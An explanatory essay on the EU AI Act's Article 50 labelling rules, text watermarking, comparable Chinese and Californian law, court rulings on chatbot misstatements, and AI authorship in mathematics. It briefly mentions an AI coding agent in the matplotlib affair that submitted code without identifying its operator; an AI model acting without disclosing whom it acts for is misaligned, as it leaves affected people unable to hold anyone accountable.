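Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a visible label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless people have reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption gives publishers of such text a reason to make themselves easy to find, which readers need before they can complain.

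### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. If a website drafts its diet articles with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the website is the deployer. Hobbyists have no deployer duties, but a blog that regularly earns its owner money counts as professional.

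| What people encounter | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent | Provider | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious |
| AI-generated text, images, audio or video | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark and offer a way to detect it | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar |
| A deepfake | Deployer | Add a label that people can see or hear | A lighter rule for evident art, satire and fiction |
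| Published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Add a label that people can see or hear | Human review together with editorial responsibility |

Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Deployers had no extra time. An article published in July needs no label, but one generated in July and published in August does.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text in July 2026 and left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. A voluntary code of practice adds technical instructions that companies can follow, if they sign the code, to show that they comply with the law. The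 Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

When a company's employees use AI under its instructions, the company alone is the deployer, so the duty to label falls on the diet website and not on the editor who prepared the article. This makes it harder to turn her into the moral crumple zone. The website also keeps the duty when it hires a freelancer, as long as it stays in control of the work.

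### The exception for reviewed text

The duty to label text applies when a fairly large, open-ended number of people can read the text, even if they have to subscribe. The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments that merit debate. One of its examples is a lifestyle website's article on how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women, so the article about diets for type 2 diabetes clearly falls within the rule. The rule does not cover an AI-generated fantasy novel.

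To leave out the label, a publisher needs either human review or editorial control. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text. Editorial control means that somebody, such as an editor-in-chief, uses their authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Both include fact-checking, which the Commission calls the minimum for a review.

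Correcting spelling and grammar does not count as the review that lets a publisher omit the AI label, and neither does quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content. An editorial policy is not enough if nobody applies it to the article. Review by a second AI system does not count either, even if a person then corrects the grammar.

Reviewers need to know the subject, which could be a problem for a lifestyle website. An editor who knows nothing about diabetes can compare a sentence with a clinical guideline but may not notice that the article never mentions insulin. The website could argue that she exercised editorial control, since the Commission does not expressly require expertise for that. A dietitian's review would be safer for the website and its readers.

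The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. Suppose the editor approves a sentence advising readers to cut carbohydrates "unless you take insulin". The website then has a model shorten the article for phones, and the model drops those four words. The editor has not reviewed the version that readers see, so the website has to label it or have somebody review it again. Publishers that use AI to update old articles every month face the same choice each time.

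The publisher also needs an individual, editorial board or company with editorial responsibility, which the Commission defines as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, but a byline is unnecessary, and naming a function such as "editor-in-chief" is enough. The Economist could therefore publish a reviewed AI draft without a label or a writer's name.

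The Commission suggests that a website could put the responsible publisher's contact details in its terms and conditions. Yet it says an AI label should not go there, because people often don't read them. This difference is partly reasonable, since every reader should see a label, while only a reader with a question or complaint needs the contact details. But someone who wants to know whether anybody takes responsibility for an article before relying on it may have to search for the answer.

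Editorial responsibility also requires less than accountable authorship. The publisher has to name someone who can be contacted, but Article 50 does not require that person to reply, print a correction or compensate a reader who was harmed. The Commission wants "editorial responsibility" read in line with European media law, which defines it as effective control over what is published, whether or not national law makes the publisher liable. Whether the reader can recover damages for a false statement depends on other laws.

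### The diet article under the rule

| Version of the article | Does it need a visible label? |
|---|---|
| Unsigned, and nobody reviewed it | Yes |
| Unsigned, but a dietitian checked it and the website names the responsible company | No |
| Signed by an editor who checked the facts but missed the insulin error | No |
| Signed by an editor who did not read it | Yes |
| Labelled, and nobody reviewed it | It has one, and Article 50 requires no review |
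| Answer from a chatbot in a private conversation | No, but the provider must say that the user is dealing with AI |

These answers would be the same without the false sentence about insulin, because the exception depends on whether a genuine review took place, and an editor can review an article carefully and still miss an error. If the publisher labels the unreviewed article, the article is lawful under Article 50 without anyone taking editorial responsibility for it, but the label does not make it any safer.

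A chatbot's answer falls outside the rule for text because nobody has published it. The European Commission gives the example of a news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. Advice that a consultant drafts with AI for one client is outside the rule too. These exclusions fit the rule's purpose of protecting public information, but they cover much of the advice that people act on. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people the same false advice about insulin in separate conversations, the rule would not apply, even though the advice might reach more readers than the website's article.

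The provider must instead tell those readers, no later than the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms of use is not enough. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for health, legal and financial advice, where people are more likely to be misled. The notice warns users against relying too heavily on the system, but it does not mean that anyone has checked the answer or accepted responsibility for it.

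The rule for text covers an AI-generated answer if someone publishes it. A nutritionist who pastes the answer into her professional blog becomes a deployer, and must either label the post as AI-generated or check it and take editorial responsibility for it.

### What watermarks and signed metadata record

Software can recognise a machine-readable mark even when people cannot see it. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code of practice requires at least two kinds of mark on most content, usually signed metadata and a watermark.

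Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. To sign it, the provider's software calculates a short code from the content, adds the time, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the provider's public key. If someone changes a single pixel of a signed picture, the code no longer matches. But a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the metadata, and text copied into an email loses its metadata too.

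A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and nudges the model towards green words. The sorting changes with every word, so readers don't notice the pattern. A detector that has the key repeats the sorting and counts the green words.

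Unmarked text should contain about as many green words as red ones. If a watermark raises the green share to 65%, a 200-word text will have 130 green words, and an unmarked text would have that many by chance less than one time in 50,000. A 40-word text will have 26, which an unmarked text would reach by chance about one time in 25. A detector would therefore wrongly flag human-written text more often when the text is short. The code exempts texts under 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Rewriting the article also weakens the signal, because it removes green words.

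Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no marking technique can yet meet all four of the law's requirements: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and the ability to work across different companies' systems. Researchers also lack common tests for comparing techniques. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, anyone checking a text may have to try one company's detector after another.

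Even a perfect mark would not help an injured reader find the website that published the content. A signature can show whose AI system made a picture, but the publisher is usually somebody else. The European Commission states that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose, citing data protection law. There is a good reason for this restriction, since a mark that named the user would expose whistleblowers and private individuals as well as careless publishers.

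Providers must still mark text that falls under the exception for reviewed text, so an article that an editor has checked can appear without a label and still carry the model's watermark. Most readers will not find the watermark, because the code lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). Those experts include journalists and fact-checkers, so a publisher that lawfully omits the label can still face a news story about its use of AI. In the experiment with American health posts, that kind of exposure reduced trust far more than an upfront notice did.

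### Agents that name whom they act for

The European Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to AI agents. It says providers should design agents to disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. This is because an agent uses authority that somebody has delegated to it, and somebody is accountable for the consequences of its actions. If an agent books a hotel room or agrees to a contract, the other party needs to know who will pay.

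Such a disclosure would have helped Scott Shambaugh in the matplotlib affair. The Commission lists coding agents and social media bots among the systems that need to identify themselves, and an open-source licence does not exempt them. If the guidance had applied in February and the agent's software had followed it, the agent would have named its operator when it first submitted code.

The name might still have been false. Software can disclose only what its operator has entered, and someone who installs an open-source agent at home can delete the instruction to disclose anything. The Commission mentions Europe's planned digital identity wallets as a way for an agent to carry verified credentials. That would make a false name harder to use if the sites where agents act require those credentials.

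The legal basis is also uncertain. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the person behind it appears in the non-binding guidelines, so a court might not enforce it. The operator of the matplotlib agent might also have avoided a deployer's duties by showing that the "social experiment" was purely personal.

The guidance is right to distinguish acting for someone from supplying information, but false information can also do harm. A person who reads an unreviewed article about insulin learns only that AI wrote it, whereas someone who receives an agent's email about a hotel booking should learn who sent it.

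### Deepfakes and art

A publisher must label a deepfake even if it takes editorial responsibility for it. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A newspaper that publishes an AI-generated video of a politician giving a speech must therefore label it, even if its editors reviewed the video carefully and every word of the speech is accurate. If an editor confirms that a sentence about insulin is true, it matters little who wrote it, but a generated video is still not a recording of a real event, however carefully an editor checks it.

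The disclosure rule is lighter for deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a cinema film with a digital replica of a dead actor does not need a label in the middle of the scene. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, and applies the ordinary rule when a work both informs and entertains. Garina notes that there is no detailed guidance on what the lighter disclosure should look like.

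For written art, the main question is whether the law requires a label at all. AI-generated novels need no label, so self-published genre fiction on Amazon can appear without one, even if readers might want to know. An AI-generated book on climate change does need a label if no competent person has reviewed it. An invented memoir of addiction falls in between, because it has a novel's plot but readers may take it as evidence about public health. A publisher could avoid the question by checking whether the events happened.

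### What the exception rewards

The exception lets publishers choose between checking an article and labelling it, and their choice depends on how much a label would cost them. If a check costs €20, as in the earlier example, an honest publisher that cares only about money will check an article if the label would lose it more than €20 in income from readers and advertising. The label experiments suggest that the loss is usually small. For an article that earns €15, a label is almost certainly cheaper. The exception gives a stronger incentive to newspapers and health publishers whose subscribers pay for human work.

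A dishonest publisher can also omit the label and pretend that somebody has reviewed the article. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. Suppose a website with a turnover of €1 million publishes 1,000 AI drafts a year. Checking them would cost €20,000, and the largest possible fine is €30,000. If the website risks one such fine a year, pretending is cheaper on average than checking if the chance of being fined is below two-thirds.

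Regulators will find it hard to prove that a publisher only pretended to review an article. According to Freshfields, publishers that sign the code must name who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews, but they need not record each review. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. This spares newspapers much paperwork, but an inspector who asks about one article may find a good policy and no evidence that anyone followed it. Keeping the editor's notes, with the sources she opened, would protect an honest publisher and take little work. Inspectors could also choose articles at random and ask the editor to explain them.

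The main objection to the exception is that readers of a reviewed article never learn that AI drafted it. Most of Toff and Simon's participants wanted to be told. They may have reasons that no review would address, such as concern about journalists' jobs. Readers who know that AI wrote a draft can also look for its typical mistakes, for example by checking that the references exist.

The argument for the exception is that a label may mislead readers of a carefully checked article. Altay and Gilardi found that people take an unexplained AI label to mean that no person was involved. If every article made with AI carried the same label, readers could not tell the dietitian's careful revision from an unread draft.

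This argument is stronger against a bare label than against a fuller notice. Article 50 allows a website to tell readers that AI drafted an article, that a named dietitian checked it, and that a named editor is responsible for it. In Prajod and colleagues' small study, a long notice of this kind did not increase trust, so few publishers are likely to volunteer one. For health articles, where an error can put a reader in hospital, lawmakers could reasonably require the notice even if it reduces trust somewhat. For a reviewed summary of a town council meeting, the present exception seems enough.

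### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content contain no exception for text that an editor has checked and a publisher stands behind. The government issued the Measures in March 2025, and they have applied since 1 September 2025. AI services that converse or write like a person must display a visible notice on or around their text, whether it is an article or a chatbot's private answer. People who post AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it.

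China also imposes duties on platforms, whereas the AI Act only encourages platforms that merely host other people's content to preserve labels. A Chinese platform has to check each file's metadata for an AI mark. If it finds one, it tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user has declared AI use, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

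The hidden marks also differ. In China, the metadata must contain the name or code of the service provider and a number for the item. Users can ask for a version without the visible notice if they accept the duty to label it, and the provider must keep records of who received it for at least six months. These records may let the authorities trace an unlabelled article to the person who generated it, but the article's readers cannot see them. This arrangement makes writers answerable to the state, while the European exception is meant to make publishers answerable to the public.

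California's AI Transparency Act resembles the European rules for providers but does not cover text. Legislators passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment set it to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors must offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible notice to images, video and audio. They must also embed a hidden notice with the company's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

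Under this Act, the diet website's illustration might carry a hidden record of the system that made it, but the false sentence about insulin beneath it would not. The Act's requirements do not depend on whether anyone reviewed the article or who is responsible for it. An injured reader in California would have to rely on the general law of negligence and publishing.

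## Who answers for AI outputs in courts and in scholarship

A reader who follows the diet website's advice and ends up in hospital gets no compensation from labelling laws, so she would have to persuade a court that somebody owes her money. Courts decide who answers for an output after it has done harm, whereas journals decide in advance, when they choose whose names may appear on a paper.

### Chatbots on company websites

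Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and according to its chatbot, they could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

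In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated Moffatt's complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave false information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

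Löhr had argued that nobody is accountable to a customer when a home assistant says something false about a film. Rivers took nearly the opposite view of a website's chatbot, without needing a new theory of responsibility.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in a case about medical qualifications. The managing directors of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, are two doctors known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered that they were. In reply to further questions, it gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man has completed specialist training.

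A consumer association sued for an injunction under the law against misleading commercial practices. Aesthetify admitted that the chatbot's answers were false but denied that they were its own conduct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the sentences. It said it could not have foreseen the error because it had supplied the chatbot with accurate texts from its own website. It also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

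The judges rejected all of this. They held that a company can act through software even if nobody can follow how the software arrives at a particular answer. After the complaint, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter that suppresses the German word for a specialist doctor, and the judges took this as proof that it had enough control over the chatbot. They did not regard the chatbot as a third party whose wrongdoing the company had merely failed to prevent. Foreseeability did not matter in their view, and in any case they thought it obvious that people considering cosmetic treatment would ask about qualifications. They also rejected the argument that customers distrust chatbots, reasoning that a company that believed this would be unlikely to put one on its website.

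This reasoning counters Matthias's argument about learning machines, at least for businesses that can restrict what a chatbot discusses. Aesthetify could predict the question even though it couldn't predict the chatbot's exact wording. However, some of the company's other doctors had been specialists, and the remedy, a filter that blocks the word, presumably stops the chatbot from mentioning that too.

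The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. For each culpable breach, a court could fine the company up to €250,000 or detain its managing directors. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June because the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. They also did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions.

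DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) concludes that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. This conclusion fits Hamm, where the association sought an injunction and did not have to prove fault, but it overstates the Canadian decision, which rested on a failure to take reasonable care. As of June 2026, the law firm knew of no comparable American ruling. But a California statute, AB 316, already bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

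### False statements about other people

A chatbot's false answer about someone who has never used it is harder to deal with than a false answer to a customer. An airline knows its own refund rules and can check what its chatbot tells customers about them, but the developer of a general chatbot can't check everything it might say about every living person. The person described may never see the answer, and has no dealings with the company that could give it a duty to them.

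In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

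The court gave several reasons, each sufficient by itself. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, since ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the document and OpenAI warned users that its system could make mistakes. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, as American law requires of plaintiffs who are public figures. He had also suffered no loss, because the only person who read the accusation did not believe it.

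The Walters judgment therefore gives little guidance on cases where the reader does believe a false output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI-generated search summary had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company said customers had cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year because its chatbot had linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He said he had alerted Meta months before. They settled, so no court ruled on whether a company is at fault if it leaves a known falsehood uncorrected. Such a claim would be much stronger than Walters's, because it would not depend on the company foreseeing one error among millions.

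Disclaimers helped OpenAI because they made it less reasonable to take the output as fact and were evidence that the company had been careful. In Hamm, however, Aesthetify's argument that customers generally know AI makes mistakes failed. The outcomes differed partly because the law differed, but also because Aesthetify used its chatbot to attract customers and could not reasonably expect them to distrust its statements about the company's own doctors.

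A general warning also does little to protect the person a falsehood is about. A customer can read the notice and decide to check the answer, but reading it could not have protected Walters. The same warning appears beside true and false answers, so users can't tell from it which accusations to check. If a court treats such notices as a complete defence, a company could advertise its chatbot as reliable and then escape liability on the grounds that nobody should have relied on it.

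### Products that injure people

European product liability law lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without having to prove negligence or establish who made a statement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends these rules to software, including AI systems used over the internet, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

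The claimant must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Since she will rarely know how an AI system works, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely. A contract cannot remove the manufacturer's liability, though a clear warning may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

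The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It would cover an overdose caused by a defect in an insulin-dosing app, for example. It does not cover Moffatt's extra spending on flights or the harm to reputation that Walters alleged.

The diet article is different because the directive does not treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the earlier directive, a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. She would have had to rely on other law, such as negligence, as would a reader harmed by the website's advice about carbohydrates.

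If a chatbot gives the same advice, the company can argue that the answer is information, like the newspaper's. The user can argue that the product is the software, and that a system which recommends a dangerous diet without asking about insulin lacks the safety people expect. The user's argument seems better, because the directive covers software for what it does, and a chatbot's function is to answer questions. If courts agree, a chatbot's user will have an easier claim than someone who read the same sentence in an article.

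### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scholarly publishers face less uncertainty about who must answer, because they can require a named author before they publish. Most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that COPE bars AI tools from authorship because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". AI tools also lack legal status, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

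In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) objects that many human authors fail the same test. He takes COPE's "responsibility" to mean answerability, which is an author's ability to assert the paper's conclusions and defend the methods behind them. He agrees that AI systems can't do this. But a modern medical paper may have one author who analysed the data and barely understands the hypothesis, and another who contributed expertise that nobody else on the team shares. Sometimes not even the lead author can vouch for the whole paper.

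The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Levy doubts that many listed authors meet these criteria. Mathematics has a comparable problem. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups before an AI system formalised it.

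He considers a weaker reading, on which an accountable author need only make sure that somebody investigates questions about the paper. He rejects it as too undemanding, because a research coordinator who took no part in the research could do this. But an author must meet all four criteria, and the coordinator would still fail the first, so the weaker reading doesn't make her an author. A specialist on a large team can perform the duty it describes, but a journal cannot hold an AI system to it.

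Levy sets out three options for journals. They could drop the accountability requirement, which might already oblige them to recognise AI authors. They could enforce the existing criteria and demote many human authors to a lesser category. Or they could hold each author accountable only for her own contribution, which he considers the smallest change. This last option would still exclude AI, so his disagreement with COPE is narrower than his title suggests. However, in *AI Authorship*, a shorter blog version of the argument, he calls it arbitrary to require machines to have a capacity that human authors need not have.

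When contributors are accountable only for their own parts, there can be errors that none of them answers for. Suppose a clinic records insulin doses in one unit and a statistician assumes another but otherwise analyses them correctly. Each can defend their own work, but the result is still wrong, so someone has to answer for how the parts fit together. Some journals already name a guarantor for this purpose. Levy's article names him, its only author, as responsible for its overall content "as guarantor".

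### Three ways to sign a machine's proof

Mathematicians have begun to test these rules on papers whose main argument came from AI. The share of new papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Quanta Magazine put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half by late November.

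The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) assigns credit and responsibility to people alone. A working group of mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars published it in June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It recommends that human authors alone be responsible for the correctness of a result and for its citations, whatever tools they used.

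In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the paper's author line contains only "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, said that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. The blog Computational Complexity compares this to the ATLAS Collaboration's paper on the Higgs boson, which had the collaboration's name on the author line but listed nearly three thousand people at the end. It argues that to publish in a journal, OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and appoint a corresponding author.

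OpenAI later defended its practice in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model had found the arguments for roughly $2,000 in computing, and staff had used the model to prepare the papers. OpenAI argues that a human byline would misrepresent work done by a machine, but it accepts responsibility for the proofs' correctness. One of the declaration's drafters, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, called taking all the responsibility and none of the credit a clever political move.

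The position is consistent because, in Goffman's terms, the company is the principal and the model composed the words. A commenter on the same blog objects that whoever takes the blame for a publication should also get the credit. That rule has been useful because it rewards people for being careful, but the company gains plenty of prestige from these results without claiming human authorship.

Silicon Reckoner also points out that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes leading computer science journals, would not accept the company's byline. The ACM requires every author to be an identifiable person who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. It allows pseudonyms if it has accurate contact details, but not collective authorship. These rules work well for a person who used AI as a tool, but they may leave nobody eligible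 to be the author of a proof that a model found alone, since an employee who checked the argument has not clearly contributed enough.

Anthropic (2026) lists its model as the author in a post about a result on the Riemann zeta function. The post offers readers "Claude's paper", Claude's formal version and a shorter informal note by the company. The byline shows readers how the work came about, but not who is accountable for it.

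| Practice | Who corrects an error | Who can explain the proof |
|---|---|---|
| People sign, as the Leiden Declaration recommends | The named authors | The authors, provided they have studied it |
| The company signs, as OpenAI does | OpenAI's staff, who have accepted responsibility for correctness | Perhaps nobody at first, then outside specialists |
| The model's name appears, as at Anthropic | Anthropic, which has already posted a revision that Claude prepared | Claude on request, and whoever at Anthropic understands the informal note |

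The last column matters even when Lean, the proof-checking language, has confirmed a proof. One of OpenAI's ten results shows that when two players share quantum entanglement, their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the new proof is correct but expects to need time to digest it. He found the document describing the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

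A model's explanations can be more useful in mathematics than in medicine. A patient cannot easily test a chatbot's justification of its advice about insulin, but if Claude explains why one line of a proof follows from another, a mathematician can check the explanation. It does not matter whether the model found the step that way. A model can therefore do some of an author's explaining in mathematics, but a person or company remains responsible for publishing corrections.

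Lean can check a proof, but it cannot detect a missing acknowledgement. One of the ten results established that non-sofic groups exist, which are roughly groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. OpenAI said the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argued that two recent papers showed people were not stuck on this one. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier ideas properly in their paper, and blamed the company's publicity. A named author who knows the field can receive the complaint and judge whether it is fair, whereas a company that signs collectively has to decide which employee will do so.

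Most papers will pose a different problem, because people outside the AI companies will write them using released models. Computational Complexity holds that a released model is a tool, so someone who solves an open problem with a single prompt should disclose its use but need not add the developer as an author. That seems right about the developer, which doesn't know what the user is publishing, but it would let a person sign a proof that she cannot explain. The Leiden Declaration makes her responsible for the proof's correctness, but that will not help a reader who writes to her with a question about one of its steps. Journals could ask her to explain the central argument in her own words before they accept the paper, much as the matplotlib project requires contributors to understand their code.

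### Payment and understanding

Courts can decide a case without an explanation of how an AI system produced its output. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt still won. The judges in Hamm assumed that nobody could trace the answers to a human decision, and this made no difference to their ruling. An injured person needs a defendant that the court can identify and that can pay or must obey an order to stop. A company usually meets these needs better than the employee who wrote the chatbot's instructions.

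If a lemma is wrong, a scholarly reader needs to know whether the theorem still holds, which later papers depend on the lemma, and how to repair it. She seldom wants money, so a doctoral student with no savings who understands the argument can be a better accountable author than a company worth hundreds of billions where nobody has studied it.

Lawyers who file documents with AI-generated citations must be able to explain the cases and pay a penalty, since a judge may demand both. In medical research, these responsibilities fall to different parties. Suppose a published study of low-carbohydrate diets relies on an AI system's faulty analysis of insulin doses, and a clinic adopts its recommendations. Other researchers need the study's guarantor to find the mistake and retract the paper. A patient who collapses needs compensation, and her best claim is probably against the clinic, which treated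 her and can pay, even though nobody there could have found the error.
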